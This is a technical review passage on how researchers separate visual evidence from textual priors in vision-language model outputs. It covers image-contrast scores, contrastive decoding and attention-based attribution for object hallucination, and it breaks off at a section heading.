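# Separating visual evidence from textual priors in vision-language model outputs

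## What can support a generated word besides the image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Papers also call these models large vision-language models (LVLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs). The model writes its answer one word at a time, and each new word depends on the image, the user's request and the words already written. It can therefore be hard to tell what a description is based on, even when it is correct. A model that writes "toothbrush" while describing a bathroom may be relying on a toothbrush in the photograph, or on how sentences about sinks usually continue.

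If the photograph contains no toothbrush, the word is an object hallucination, a mention of an object that is not in the image. Partly to catch such mentions, researchers have developed methods that estimate how much of a word's support came from the image and how much from the text. This kind of work is called attribution, which means assigning shares of responsibility for an output to parts of the input. Most of the evidence comes from objects that open-weight models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect, name when describing images.

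### From image to word

LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight VLM used often in this research, has a simple and typical design, which Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. Preprocessing crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. A vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images and their captions, turns each patch into a vector. A small adapter network then maps these vectors into the space in which the language model receives its words. The resulting 576 vectors, called image tokens, each represent one part of the image. They go before the prompt's text tokens (words or pieces of words), and the language model processes both as one sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that one advantage of this design is that the language model can stay largely unchanged.

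The language model is a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and the layer adds two updates to it. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, weighted by how strongly the current token attends to each. The second comes from a feed-forward step that works on one token at a time. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that, since the image tokens normally come first, their hidden states cannot contain anything from the question or the answer. Whatever a researcher reads out of them comes from the image and from what the model learned in training.

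At the last position in the sequence, the output layer converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary and then into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure. The words written so far are the generated prefix. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, write the probability of a whole response as a product over its tokens, each conditioned on the image, the prompt and the prefix:

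p(response | image, prompt) = p(token 1 | image, prompt) × p(token 2 | image, prompt, token 1) × …

In some newer models, the image enters the language model at more than one point. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one image token, and it also injects features from several encoder layers directly into deeper layers of the language model, a mechanism called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine models with three versions of DeepStack. The original version adds tokens from higher-resolution crops at the later entry points, whereas Qwen's reuses the same grid of patches with features from other encoder depths. A method that inspects or blanks only the image tokens at the input of such models may therefore leave part of the image information untouched.

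### The gain from the image

The probabilities at a single step allow a simple piece of bookkeeping. Let "text" stand for the prompt together with the generated prefix. Then

log p(word | image, text) = log p(word | text) + gain from the image

where the gain is the difference between the two log-probabilities. The first term on the right belongs to the textual prior, the probability a word would have from the prompt and generated prefix alone. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, reach the same equation through Bayes' rule, which gives the gain a second reading: it is the log of how much more probable the image becomes once one knows that this word comes next. Information theory calls the quantity conditional pointwise mutual information.

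Suppose a model has written "A dog leaps to catch a" and gives "frisbee" a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.20 without it. The natural logarithms are −0.51 and −1.61, so the gain is 1.10, which is ln 3 because the image tripled the probability. In another description, "toothbrush" also has a probability of 0.60 with the image, but 0.55 without it, so the gain is only 0.09. The probabilities with the image are the same for both words, so they don't show that the image supported "frisbee" much more. If the image lowers a word's probability from 0.20 to 0.05, the gain is −1.39, which means the image counts against the word.

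The equation is exact, but it is easy to read too much into it. A word whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.06 has the same gain as the frisbee, 1.10, though a word at 0.06 will seldom appear. The two terms also aren't shares of a whole, so the frisbee's −1.61 and 1.10, which add up to −0.51, don't give a percentage for the image's contribution. Many scores still build on the gain, and anyone using them has to decide what to give the model in place of the missing image.

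A small gain is also poor evidence that a word is wrong. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues compared word probabilities with and without the image along a caption about a man, "likely a chef", standing in a kitchen. The word "kitchen" was very likely either way because the caption already mentioned a chef, a detail that presumably came from the image. Yuan and colleagues note that image evidence can reach a word directly or through words generated earlier. In one of their examples, evidence from an officer's cap passes through "wearing" and "badge". The gain measures only what the image adds at the current step, beyond the text already generated, so some of the support counted as textual originally came from the image.

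### What "language prior" refers to

Much of the literature attributes hallucination to a "language prior", a term with more than one meaning. Favero and colleagues use it for the model's distribution over next words without the image, which includes the influence of both the prompt and the generated prefix. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, use it for the statistical patterns that a model memorised during training on text. In their example, a model is shown a green banana and answers "yellow" when asked its colour. The model has not written anything yet, so the prefix cannot have caused the error. The question mentions a banana, and bananas in text are mostly yellow. Long and colleagues concede that there is no gold-standard measurement of a prior in this sense.

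It is useful to distinguish the prompt, the prefix and the training because an experimenter can do different things with each. The user controls the prompt, which may name the object ("Is there a frisbee in this picture?") or not ("Describe the image in detail"). The prefix is the text the model has already generated, including any errors. If it mentions a sink that is not in the image, the model can become more likely to mention a toothbrush two sentences later. A researcher can delete or replace the prompt or the prefix without changing the image.

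Knowledge from training is harder to isolate because it is stored in the model's weights, which every run uses. It makes "frisbee" likely after a mention of a leaping dog, and it also determines which words a patch of the image makes more likely. Removing the image therefore shows what the trained model predicts from the particular text it is given, but does not separate the effect of training knowledge from other causes.

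### Source confounding

Several methods try to detect hallucinated objects from signals inside the model, such as the word's probability or the model's attention to the image. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that many of these signals suffer from source confounding, meaning that they assign high support to an object without showing where the support came from. In one of their examples, the model mentions toothbrushes in a bathroom photograph that contains none, and the support comes from context and text. In another, the model mentions a ski in a picture of someone on a skateboard, and the misleading support is visual, since poles and body posture suggest skiing. In a case like the ski, the image could greatly increase support for a false word. Such an increase shows that the image influenced the output, but not that it contained evidence specific to the object.

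The simplest internal signal of whether a mention is grounded in the image is the probability the model assigns to the word. AUROC is the usual measure of how well this signal detects hallucinations. It is the probability that a randomly chosen grounded mention scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so random guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two grounded mentions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two hallucinated ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the grounded mention scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

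Hasanebrahimi and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe photographs from two public collections, MSCOCO and Pascal VOC, and checked each object it named against the collections' lists of objects. The word's log-probability reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on MSCOCO and about 0.53 on Pascal VOC, which is close to chance. Source confounding would produce results like these, but other causes would too, to some extent. For example, a model can identify an object correctly but split its probability between "sofa" and "couch", which gives a low score to a word that the image fully supports.

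### Present, represented, used

Calling a word "grounded" can mean that the object is in the image, that the model represents the object, or that this representation caused the model to produce the word. A person can check the first from the image alone. Checking the second requires examining the model's hidden states, and checking the third requires explaining how the model got from those states to the output.

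Veikherman and colleagues show why the second and third need separate treatment. If a model answers that a red traffic light is green, either its internal states never contained the red light or they contained it and the model failed to use it. The answer is the same in both cases. To estimate how common each failure is, they trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether hidden states contain evidence for the right answer. They used questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. By their estimate, the evidence was present but unused in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

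They acknowledge that a probe can guess right from a spurious cue or miss evidence that is present. They therefore also ran it on altered images in which the relevant object was easier or harder to make out, and used the results to bound the true rate. The lower bounds are 77.5 and 61.0 per cent, assuming that the probe's behaviour on the altered images is a conservative guide to its behaviour on the originals. They also raised the model's attention to the region of the object. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not, which suggests that the probe was detecting something the model could use. However, the questions were about attributes of objects in the picture, so the percentages may not carry over to objects that a model invents in a free description.

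The natural way to test whether an image representation caused a word is to remove the representation and see whether the word disappears. In LLaVA-1.5, Neo and colleagues replaced the image tokens at an object's location, and those immediately around it, with an average image token computed from 50,000 other pictures. Replacing about 33 of the 576 tokens removed the object from 72 per cent of the descriptions that had previously named it. This is good causal evidence that the model was drawing on those tokens. It is weaker evidence of how often models do so in general, because the experimenters kept only images in which the model named the object and then failed to identify it once noise covered it. This selection excluded cases in which the text alone would have been enough to produce the word.

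The three answers can also differ when the generated word is correct. The picture may contain a frisbee and the image tokens may represent it, but the model may still write "frisbee" because the previous clause described a dog leaping. A benchmark that compares words with lists of objects will count that mention as grounded.

### The precedent in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation met the same problem earlier. A translation system writes each word based on the source sentence, which corresponds to the image in a VLM, and the words it has already written. It too can hallucinate, producing fluent text that has little to do with the source.

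*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) splits the support for each generated word into two shares that sum to one, one from the source sentence and one from the words already generated. Its method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the predicted word's score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs while keeping the total constant. In English–French translation, the source's share fell as the generated sentence grew longer. It dropped sharply when the model was given the beginning of an unrelated French sentence as its prefix, even if that prefix was a single token. Models trained on more sentence pairs relied more on the source, so the balance depends partly on training.

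These shares depend on choices within the method. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions because including negative ones gave patterns that looked unreasonable to them. Other methods divide the support differently. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) proposes adding random noise to the source and the prefix in turn and measuring how much the word's probability varies. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) introduced ALTI+, which estimates how much each token contributes to the next layer's representations and multiplies these contributions across layers. They provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix and found that the system then largely ignored the source.

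In both studies the experimenters altered the prefix, so it is unclear whether hallucinations that arise on their own look the same. As its developers note, ALTI+ stops at the last hidden state, before the output layer, so it cannot explain why the system chose one word over another. This work may also not transfer directly to VLMs, because the translation systems studied receive the source through a separate set of attention connections, whereas in a model like LLaVA image and text tokens share a single sequence and the same attention.

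Before Voita and colleagues, another group had trained a second decoder, the part of the system that writes the translation, without access to the source. They measured the source's influence as the difference between the two decoders' predictions. Voita and colleagues objected that even if a decoder can make a similar prediction without the source, the main model may still be using it. The same objection applies to the 0.20 for "frisbee", which is the model's prediction without the image. With the image, the model may arrive at its 0.60 in a different way.

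## What changes when the image is taken away?

The most direct way to estimate what the image adds to a word is to run the model twice on the same text. The model first describes the picture as usual. A researcher then holds the description fixed, removes or spoils the picture, feeds the same words back in and records the probability that the model now gives each of them. Comparing the two runs gives each word's gain from the image, measured against whatever replaced the picture. This measured gain is the word's image contrast:

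image contrast = log p(word | image, text) − log p(word | replacement, text)

The image can be removed entirely or replaced with a blank picture, a blurred picture, or noise. The text has to stay the same in both runs. Left to write its own text without the picture, the model would produce a different description, and there would be no common word to compare.

### Choosing the words that depend on the image

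Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, used the contrast to decide which words of an answer are worth tracing back to the picture. Their replacement is a fully blurred copy. Since they already have the answer, they append it to the question and obtain the probabilities of all its tokens in a single pass. The contrast of the whole answer, which they call a log-likelihood ratio, is the sum of the contrasts of its tokens:

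LLR(answer) = Σ [log p(token | image, question, earlier tokens) − log p(token | blurred image, question, earlier tokens)]

The analysis keeps only the tokens whose own term exceeds a threshold. It also excludes the first token of every answer, because that token's probability often drops for a different reason, namely that it determines the sentence's structure.

In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 attributes a painting to Leonardo da Vinci, but names Vincent van Gogh when given the blurred copy. When they fed the Leonardo answer back in with the blurred copy, most of its tokens kept roughly the same probability. This is expected for "painting", "was" and "by", which follow from the question and from grammar. It was also true of "da", "V" and "inci", because the first piece of a name makes the rest easy to guess. A score averaged over all the tokens would therefore understate how much the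 name depended on the picture.

Xing and colleagues also applied the contrast to whole answers, on three benchmarks whose questions are meant to require the image. On one, MMVP, blurring the image cut the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30 per cent in 25.3 per cent of cases. For Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders, the figure was 3.3 per cent. This is some evidence that LLaVA-1.5 relies more on text, but answer length also affects the measure. If each of ten tokens loses a tenth of its probability, the whole answer loses 65 per cent, so a model that gives longer answers will look more dependent on the image.

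### Three scales for the same comparison

Log-ratios have no upper or lower limit, and several groups prefer a bounded score. Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *VGS-Decoding*, work on medical images and divide the difference between the two probabilities by their sum:

VGS = (p with image − p with noisy image) / (p with image + p with noisy image)

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, divide by the larger of the two probabilities instead and call the result visual dependence. They classify a token as image-positive if its visual dependence is at least 0.25, which means that noise removes at least a quarter of its probability. A token is image-negative if its visual dependence is below −0.25, and image-invariant in between.

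Applied to the examples from the previous section, the formulas give these values:

| Example | With image | Without | Log-ratio | VGS | Visual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "frisbee" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| an unlikely word | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "toothbrush" | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| a word the image counts against | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.60 | −0.75 |

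All three scores depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities. VGS is the hyperbolic tangent of half the log-ratio, and for positive values, visual dependence is one minus e to the power of minus the log-ratio. With the same replacement image, all three rank any set of words in the same order, so none of them can detect hallucinations better than the others when each word is scored separately. The choice matters when someone adds or averages the scores, because a single extreme word can dominate a sum of log-ratios but not a sum of bounded scores.

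### A plate, a knife and a fork

Kolli and colleagues justify their score by claiming that a grounded word loses probability when the picture gets worse, while a hallucinated word keeps or gains probability because it came from the text. The second half of this claim is plausible for many hallucinations, but a word that keeps its probability is not necessarily hallucinated.

Suppose a model has written "a plate, a knife and a", and gives "fork" a probability of 0.70 with the image and 0.65 without it. The contrast, measured as the difference in natural log probability, is 0.07. The photograph could show a table with or without a fork, since the words "plate" and "knife" are enough to make "fork" likely in either case. When the text and the image could each have supplied the word alone, the contrast attributes it to the text.

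Because no probability can exceed 1, the contrast of a word can never be larger than −log p(word | text). This limit is 0.43 for the fork, however clearly the picture shows it, and 1.61 for the frisbee, which has a probability of 0.20 from text alone. For the same reason, a word to which the model gives a probability above 0.75 with the noisy picture can never qualify as image-positive under Shen and colleagues' rule. The contrast measures how much the image raised a word's probability, so it cannot be large for a predictable word, even when the word is true. A strongly negative contrast is more informative, because it means that the picture made the word less likely and the model wrote it anyway.

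Shen and colleagues' counts fit this account. They had a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs from MSCOCO in detail, and checked which class of token the named objects fell into. Most of the hallucinated objects were image-invariant tokens, but so were most of the grounded ones. They also found that about 95 per cent of hallucinations occur within three tokens of an image-invariant token, against roughly half within three tokens of an image-positive one, and concluded that hallucinations come mainly from the language side of the model. The comparison supports that conclusion less than it appears to, because most tokens in a caption are image-invariant, so nearly every word, true or false, has one close by.

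Favero and colleagues point out that some correct words also depend very little on the image, such as articles, prepositions and the end of "peanut butter" once the model has written "peanut bu".

### Why the contrast shrinks along a caption

Favero and colleagues were nonetheless interested in low dependence because of where it occurs. Instead of the probability of one word, they compare the two complete next-word distributions, p with the image and q without it, using the Hellinger distance:

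H(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no words. In LLaVA's captions for MSCOCO photographs, the distance fell as the caption grew longer. Hallucinated objects were rare near the beginning and more frequent later.

Much of the vocabulary is irrelevant at any given step, so Favero and colleagues also took the word that the model ranks first with the image and checked its rank without the image. They found that this rank, averaged over 5,000 captions, approaches 1 after about 30 tokens. From then on, the image seldom changes which word is most likely.

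*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in the contrast of individual tokens in captions of 30 MSCOCO photographs. For LLaVA-1.5, the average fell from 0.39 in the first half of the caption to 0.07 in the second. For Shikra, another open-weight model, it fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

The decline seems well supported, but it has at least two possible explanations. The model may lose track of the picture as the text gets longer. It may also need the picture less, because the caption, which both runs include, already contains most of what the picture shows. Favero and colleagues acknowledge that the decline would be harmless in the second case. Their test with yes/no questions about objects gives some support to the first. When they lengthened the prompt with neutral instructions about the format and scoring of the answer,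 LLaVA-7B's accuracy fell from 64.9 to 55.6 per cent, although the added text contained no information about the picture. Instructions can affect answers in other ways too, so this result is only suggestive. The overlap between late words and hallucinated words is also inconclusive, because a model tends to name the obvious objects first, and the later ones may be harder to see as well as further from the image tokens. A cleaner comparison would place the same object early in one description and late in another.

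### What to put in the picture's place

So far, "without the image" has meant several different things. Favero and colleagues mask the image tokens, so the model has only text to work from. Zhao and colleagues keep the token positions but fill them with zeros. Xing and colleagues blur the picture completely. Shen and colleagues want to keep a faint trace of the image available to the model, so they add random noise at step 900 on a scale where step 1,000 leaves nothing of the original. Kolli and colleagues add a mixture of two kinds of noise once, before the model starts its answer.

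Masking the picture measures what it contributes compared with no picture, while adding light noise measures what its finer detail contributes. If a dog remains recognisable through the noise, "dog" will have a small contrast even if the model relies entirely on the picture. Shen and colleagues found that less noise generally moves visual dependence towards zero. The three classes therefore depend on the noise level, and a token can change from image-positive to image-invariant even when the model and the original picture stay the same.

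A replacement image can also add evidence of its own. For example, a fully blurred photograph looks rather like fog. If the caption mentions fog, blurring may raise the probability of the word "fog", and comparing the two probabilities would then wrongly suggest that the original picture was evidence against it.

Removing the image altogether avoids this difficulty but creates another. VLMs are rarely trained to describe a missing image or a grid of zeros, so these inputs are out of distribution. The resulting probabilities may reflect the model's response to an unfamiliar input more than its textual prior, and comparing outputs with and without the image mixes the two effects.

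To test whether zeros cause this kind of problem, Zhao and colleagues compared them with three alternatives in LLaVA-1.5: a vector trained on 100 images to represent "no visual input", the original image tokens in shuffled order, and random noise with the same variance as the image tokens. They used each version of the contrast to steer the model's answers on part of MMHalBench, a set of open questions about images, and had a GPT model score the answers. Zeros scored 3.55, the trained vector 3.48, shuffling 3.22, and noise 3.15. The researchers conclude that zeros are not uniquely harmful. However, the test measured the quality of the steered answers, not whether the contrast was accurate for any particular word. The shuffling result is also hard to interpret because shuffled tokens still carry what each patch contained, which may be enough for a model to name a frisbee.

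A replacement can fail. For InstructBLIP, Zhao and colleagues found a contrast of approximately zero throughout. In this model, a module called a Q-Former condenses the image features using a fixed set of learned query vectors before they reach the language model, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing contrast to the dominance of these queries. Yet in their tests InstructBLIP correctly answered up to 89 per cent of yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture, which it could hardly do without using the picture. When Favero and colleagues masked the image tokens inside the Q-Former, they obtained a contrast strong enough to change the model's captions. The near-zero values therefore probably result more from how the image was blanked than from InstructBLIP's reliance on text. The same concern applies to models that feed image features into deeper layers.

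### How well the contrast detects hallucinations

Zhao and colleagues are among the few to test directly whether the contrast can detect hallucinated words. They had a model caption MSCOCO photographs, labelled the words that named absent objects, and checked whether those words had a lower contrast than the rest. The AUROC was 0.588 on 50 photographs and 0.574 on 100 photographs, where 115 of 9,397 words were hallucinated. The average contrast was only very slightly lower for hallucinated words, at 0.185 against 0.211 for the rest. The contrast still carries some information, since 1.60 per cent of words in the lowest decile by contrast were hallucinated, compared with 0.43 per cent in the ninth decile.

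They present the first result as a success because two simpler signals did worse on the same captions. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, had an AUROC of 0.380, and the probability of the most likely word had an AUROC of 0.401. But a signal with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank words the wrong way round, so it can still be useful if its sign is reversed. Reversing the signs turns 0.380 into 0.620 and 0.401 into 0.599, both higher than the contrast's 0.588.

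This comparison rules out the claim that the contrast beat uncertainty signals that contained nothing useful. It doesn't prove that entropy is the better detector, because choosing the sign after seeing the answers favours entropy and the samples are small. With 115 hallucinated words, chance alone can move an AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the modest AUROC values to the rarity of hallucinated words, which make up about 1.2 per cent of the total. Rarity makes an AUROC less precise but does not by itself push it towards 0.5. The comparison group is a more serious problem. The "grounded" class averages about 94 words per photograph, so it appears to include all the remaining words in the caption, even function words such as "the" and "with". Function words have low contrast for reasons unrelated to truth, and mixing them with real objects obscures the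 difference that the test is supposed to measure. A test of how well the contrast detects hallucinations would need to compare hallucinated objects with correctly named ones.

Averaging the contrast over a whole caption removed the signal, because one false object among ninety other words barely changes the mean. The mean contrast distinguished captions with a hallucination from those without one at an AUROC of 0.464, where chance is 0.5.

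### What contrastive decoding reveals about the contrast

Most work on the image contrast uses it to change what the model writes. In contrastive decoding, the program compares the two runs at every step and raises the score of candidate words that the image made more likely:

adjusted score = log p(word | image, text) + w × image contrast

M3ID, a method by Favero and colleagues, increases the weight w with the number t of tokens written, to compensate for the image's fading influence. The weight is e^(λt) − 1. The best value of λ was 0.02, which gives a weight of about 0.8 after 30 tokens and 6.4 after 100. M3ID applies the correction only when the model gives no next token a high probability, because otherwise it would damage ordinary grammar.

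This method's failures illustrate the fork problem. When the correction was too strong, LLaVA described a dog on a leash but left out the man walking it. For another picture, it listed the street, the pavement and the fire hydrant but not the van in the middle. The man and the van were both in the images, but according to Favero and colleagues, the method suppressed them because the text alone already made them likely. With well-chosen settings, M3ID kept both. For the 7B model, it removed the hallucinations from 16.2 per cent of captions and introduced new ones in 3.0 per cent.

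Reliable reductions in hallucinations from contrastive decoding would be indirect evidence that the contrast tracks them, but the results are mixed. Shen and colleagues tested visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which uses a noisy copy of the picture, in five combinations of model and training data. In four of the five, VCD produced more captions with hallucinations than ordinary decoding did, even at the best of three noise levels. They suspect that VCD cannot correct hallucinations in image-invariant tokens, where the runs with the original and noisy pictures agree. In medical tests by Kolli and colleagues, VCD gave less accurate answers in five of six settings than greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word.

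Where scores do improve, the contrast may not be the reason. SAFE, the decoding method of Zhao and colleagues, uses beam search, which follows several candidate sentences at once and keeps the most probable. On POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.9 per cent with ordinary sampling and 89.0 per cent with SAFE when the absent objects were chosen at random. Beam search alone reached 86.7 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the gain. When the questions asked about absent objects that often accompany the ones in the picture, such as a fork when only a knife is shown, beam search alone scored higher than SAFE, at 83.6 against 82.6 per cent.

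On MMHalBench, SAFE more than doubled the score of the next best method. Zhao and colleagues urge caution because the benchmark has 96 questions and a single GPT model as judge. They also attribute part of the improvement to SAFE's shorter, more guarded answers. Shorter answers contain fewer errors even when the model is no better at interpreting the image.

Kolli and colleagues' method, VGS-Decoding, multiplies each word's probability by a factor that depends on its VGS. It improved on greedy decoding in all six medical settings, by 0.1 to 9.1 percentage points. The largest gains came with MedGemma, a medical model from Google. On one of the two benchmarks, MedGemma gained 8.2 points with VGS-Decoding and 7.1 with DoLA, which contrasts early and late layers of a single run and never alters the picture. Most of that gain may therefore have nothing to do with grounding. DoLA did not help LLaVA-Med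 in the same way, so that model's results are better evidence that the image comparison helps. Even those results cover only answer accuracy, and Kolli and colleagues did not test whether words with a low VGS were hallucinated.

### Where the two runs diverge inside the model

The probabilities come from the last step of the computation, but a researcher can compare the runs with and without the image at every layer. Long and colleagues did this for ten models and six benchmarks of questions about images. They took the hidden state at the last token of the question from each run and measured the cosine distance between the two, which depends on the angle between the vectors. They then grouped the questions by whether removing the image changed the model's answer.

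In the early layers, the distance was about the same for both groups. From a certain layer on, it grew much more for the questions whose answer depended on the image. Long and colleagues call this layer the visual integration point. It lies around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20 to 22 in Gemma-3-4B, and at about 60 per cent of the model's depth in three sizes of Gemma 3. The researchers chose the layer for each model by hand from the plotted distances, though they also describe an automatic procedure.

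Part of this pattern follows from grouping the questions by whether their answer changed. The model computes its answer from the final hidden state, so the last layers could be expected to differ more for the questions where it changed. It is more informative that the gap opens so late, and at a similar depth across benchmarks. This does not show that earlier layers ignore the image, since they may be moving visual information between other tokens before any of it reaches the last token.

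Long and colleagues average the distance over all layers from the integration point onwards and call the result total visual integration. On VLind-Bench, which tests whether models fall back on textual expectations, this average had a rank correlation of 0.72 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly. The correlation for the difference between the two runs' outputs was only 0.30. Hidden states thus seem to preserve differences that the final probabilities don't show. But this advantage nearly disappeared with InternVL3-8B on another benchmark, ViLP, where the correlations were 0.57 and 0.56.

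The benchmarks also contribute to the high correlation, because a model has to use the picture to answer them correctly. When Long and colleagues increased Qwen's attention to the image, total visual integration almost quadrupled, from 0.038 to 0.144, while accuracy rose only from 50.0 to 52.3 per cent. The picture affected the hidden states much more, but most of that effect did not correct wrong answers. The measure also describes the moment before the answer begins. Applying it to "fork" in the middle of a caption would require repeating the comparison at that word, with "a plate, a knife and a" present in both runs.

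## Do attention weights show where a word came from?

Comparing runs with and without the picture takes extra computation, and the result depends on what replaces the picture. The model already computes attention weights as it generates each word, so using them requires neither a second run nor a replacement picture. Each weight measures how strongly the current position draws on one earlier token, so many researchers have treated the weights as a record of which parts of the input the model used.

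At every layer, the model computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key determines how much attention weight the earlier token gets, and a softmax function scales the weights so that they sum to one. The layer then adds up the tokens' values in proportion to their weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel at each layer, each with its own queries, keys and values.

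### Two sums over the same weights

Let α(t, j) be the weight that one head at one layer gives to token j at position t, the position from which the model predicts the word. The attention that a group of tokens G receives at layer ℓ is the sum of these weights over the group, averaged over the H heads:

A_ℓ(G) = (1/H) Σ_heads Σ_{j in G} α(t, j)

The summed visual attention ratio (SVAR), which Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, applies this to the image tokens and adds up the middle layers. The prelim attention score (PAS), from Hoang and colleagues (2026), applies it to the generated prefix:

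SVAR(word) = Σ_{ℓ in middle layers} A_ℓ(image)

PAS(word) = Σ_{ℓ in chosen layers} A_ℓ(prefix)

A high SVAR is supposed to indicate that the word came from the image, and a high PAS that it came from the text.

If the image and the prefix were the only things a model could attend to, the two scores would carry the same information when computed over the same layers, because one would rise by exactly as much as the other fell. But the prompt also receives attention, and so do special tokens, such as the markers that open and close the user's turn:

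A_ℓ(image) + A_ℓ(prefix) + A_ℓ(prompt) + A_ℓ(special tokens) = 1

Suppose that "frisbee" gives 0.20 of its attention to the image, 0.15 to the prefix, 0.10 to the prompt and 0.55 to special tokens, while "toothbrush" gives them 0.20, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.35. Both words give the image the same attention, but "toothbrush" gives the prefix more than twice as much as "frisbee" does. The large shares for special tokens are plausible. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) shows a response by LLaVA-OneVision-7B in which the first input token, a marker with no content, receives about 0.3 of all attention.

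*SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) gives some independent support for using the middle layers. It compared attention maps for different prompts about the same picture. Early and late layers attended to nearly the same few regions whatever the prompt. In the middle layers, attention moved to a menu board when the prompt was about the price of an espresso and to a wall clock when it was about the time. However, this finding concerns where attention falls within the image, and SVAR discards that information by summing attention over all the image tokens.

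### Attention peaks on words that need the image

Gupta and colleagues designed a task in which the image and the text are unrelated. The model receives a photograph of a fruit and an arithmetic puzzle, and has to answer both in a fixed form: "The fruit in the image is … The answer to the math puzzle is …". They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. They averaged attention over all layers and subtracted each token group's average, so that a group with constantly high attention, like the opening marker, would not dominate the result.

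Attention to the image peaked when the model wrote the name of the fruit. It was low to moderate during "The fruit in the image is". When the model answered the puzzle, attention to the image dropped and attention to the puzzle's text peaked. When the researchers reversed the order of the two tasks, the order of the peaks reversed too. With two questions about a chart, attention to the image rose for each answer, so it does not simply fade as a response gets longer.

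The peaks do not line up exactly with the words, because the model processes the token it has just written to predict the next one, and both tokens affect the attention weights. Attention to the image therefore stays high for one step after "strawberry", even if the next token is a full stop. In a description, a function word right after an object's name could score high for the same reason.

To test whether the model needed the attention at these peaks, Gupta and colleagues blocked it in two ways. The milder version stopped only the position about to produce the fruit's name from attending to the image. Earlier text tokens could still attend to the image and might have passed information from it to that position. The stricter version stopped all tokens after the image from attending to it. The table gives the percentage of fruits that each model identified correctly.

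| Model | No blocking | Fruit name, current position only | Fruit name, all text positions | Introductory words, all text positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking attention to the image at the fruit's name greatly reduced accuracy in all four models, while blocking it during the introductory words did not. This is good evidence that attention at the peaks affects the output. The slight improvements in the last column probably mean little, since blocking the empty opening marker also raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, to 71.1 per cent.

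The stricter version hurt performance more in both 7B models, which suggests that some of the image information reached the answer through text tokens. The smallest model did worse under the milder version because it more often denied that there was a fruit or inserted a word from the puzzle, as in "the fruit in the image is money". LLaVA-OneVision-7B mostly named common fruits. With the image fully blocked, it called 104 of 179 strawberries bananas, a rough indication of its textual prior after "The fruit in the image is".

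Attention to the words already written grew steadily through the response. When Gupta and colleagues blocked it throughout, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave a valid answer about the fruit in only 25.9 per cent of cases, down from 93.8 per cent, and the models got stuck repeating phrases such as "the fruit the fruit". Attention to the prefix helps keep a sentence grammatical and coherent, wherever its nouns came from. A high PAS is therefore weak evidence that an object's name came from the text, especially late in a description, where hallucinated objects are also more common.

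More attention to the image can also make answers worse. On a task of finding the differences between a picture and a misleading caption, Gupta and colleagues increased LLaVA-OneVision-7B's attention to the image throughout the response, and the share of fully correct answers fell from 21.3 to 8.6 per cent. The share rose to 49.8 per cent when they instead increased attention to the image only at the words describing the picture, and to the caption only at the words describing the caption. Increasing attention to the image throughout raises the image's share of attention for every word, so a summed score would go up while the answers got worse.

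### Image information that travels through the text

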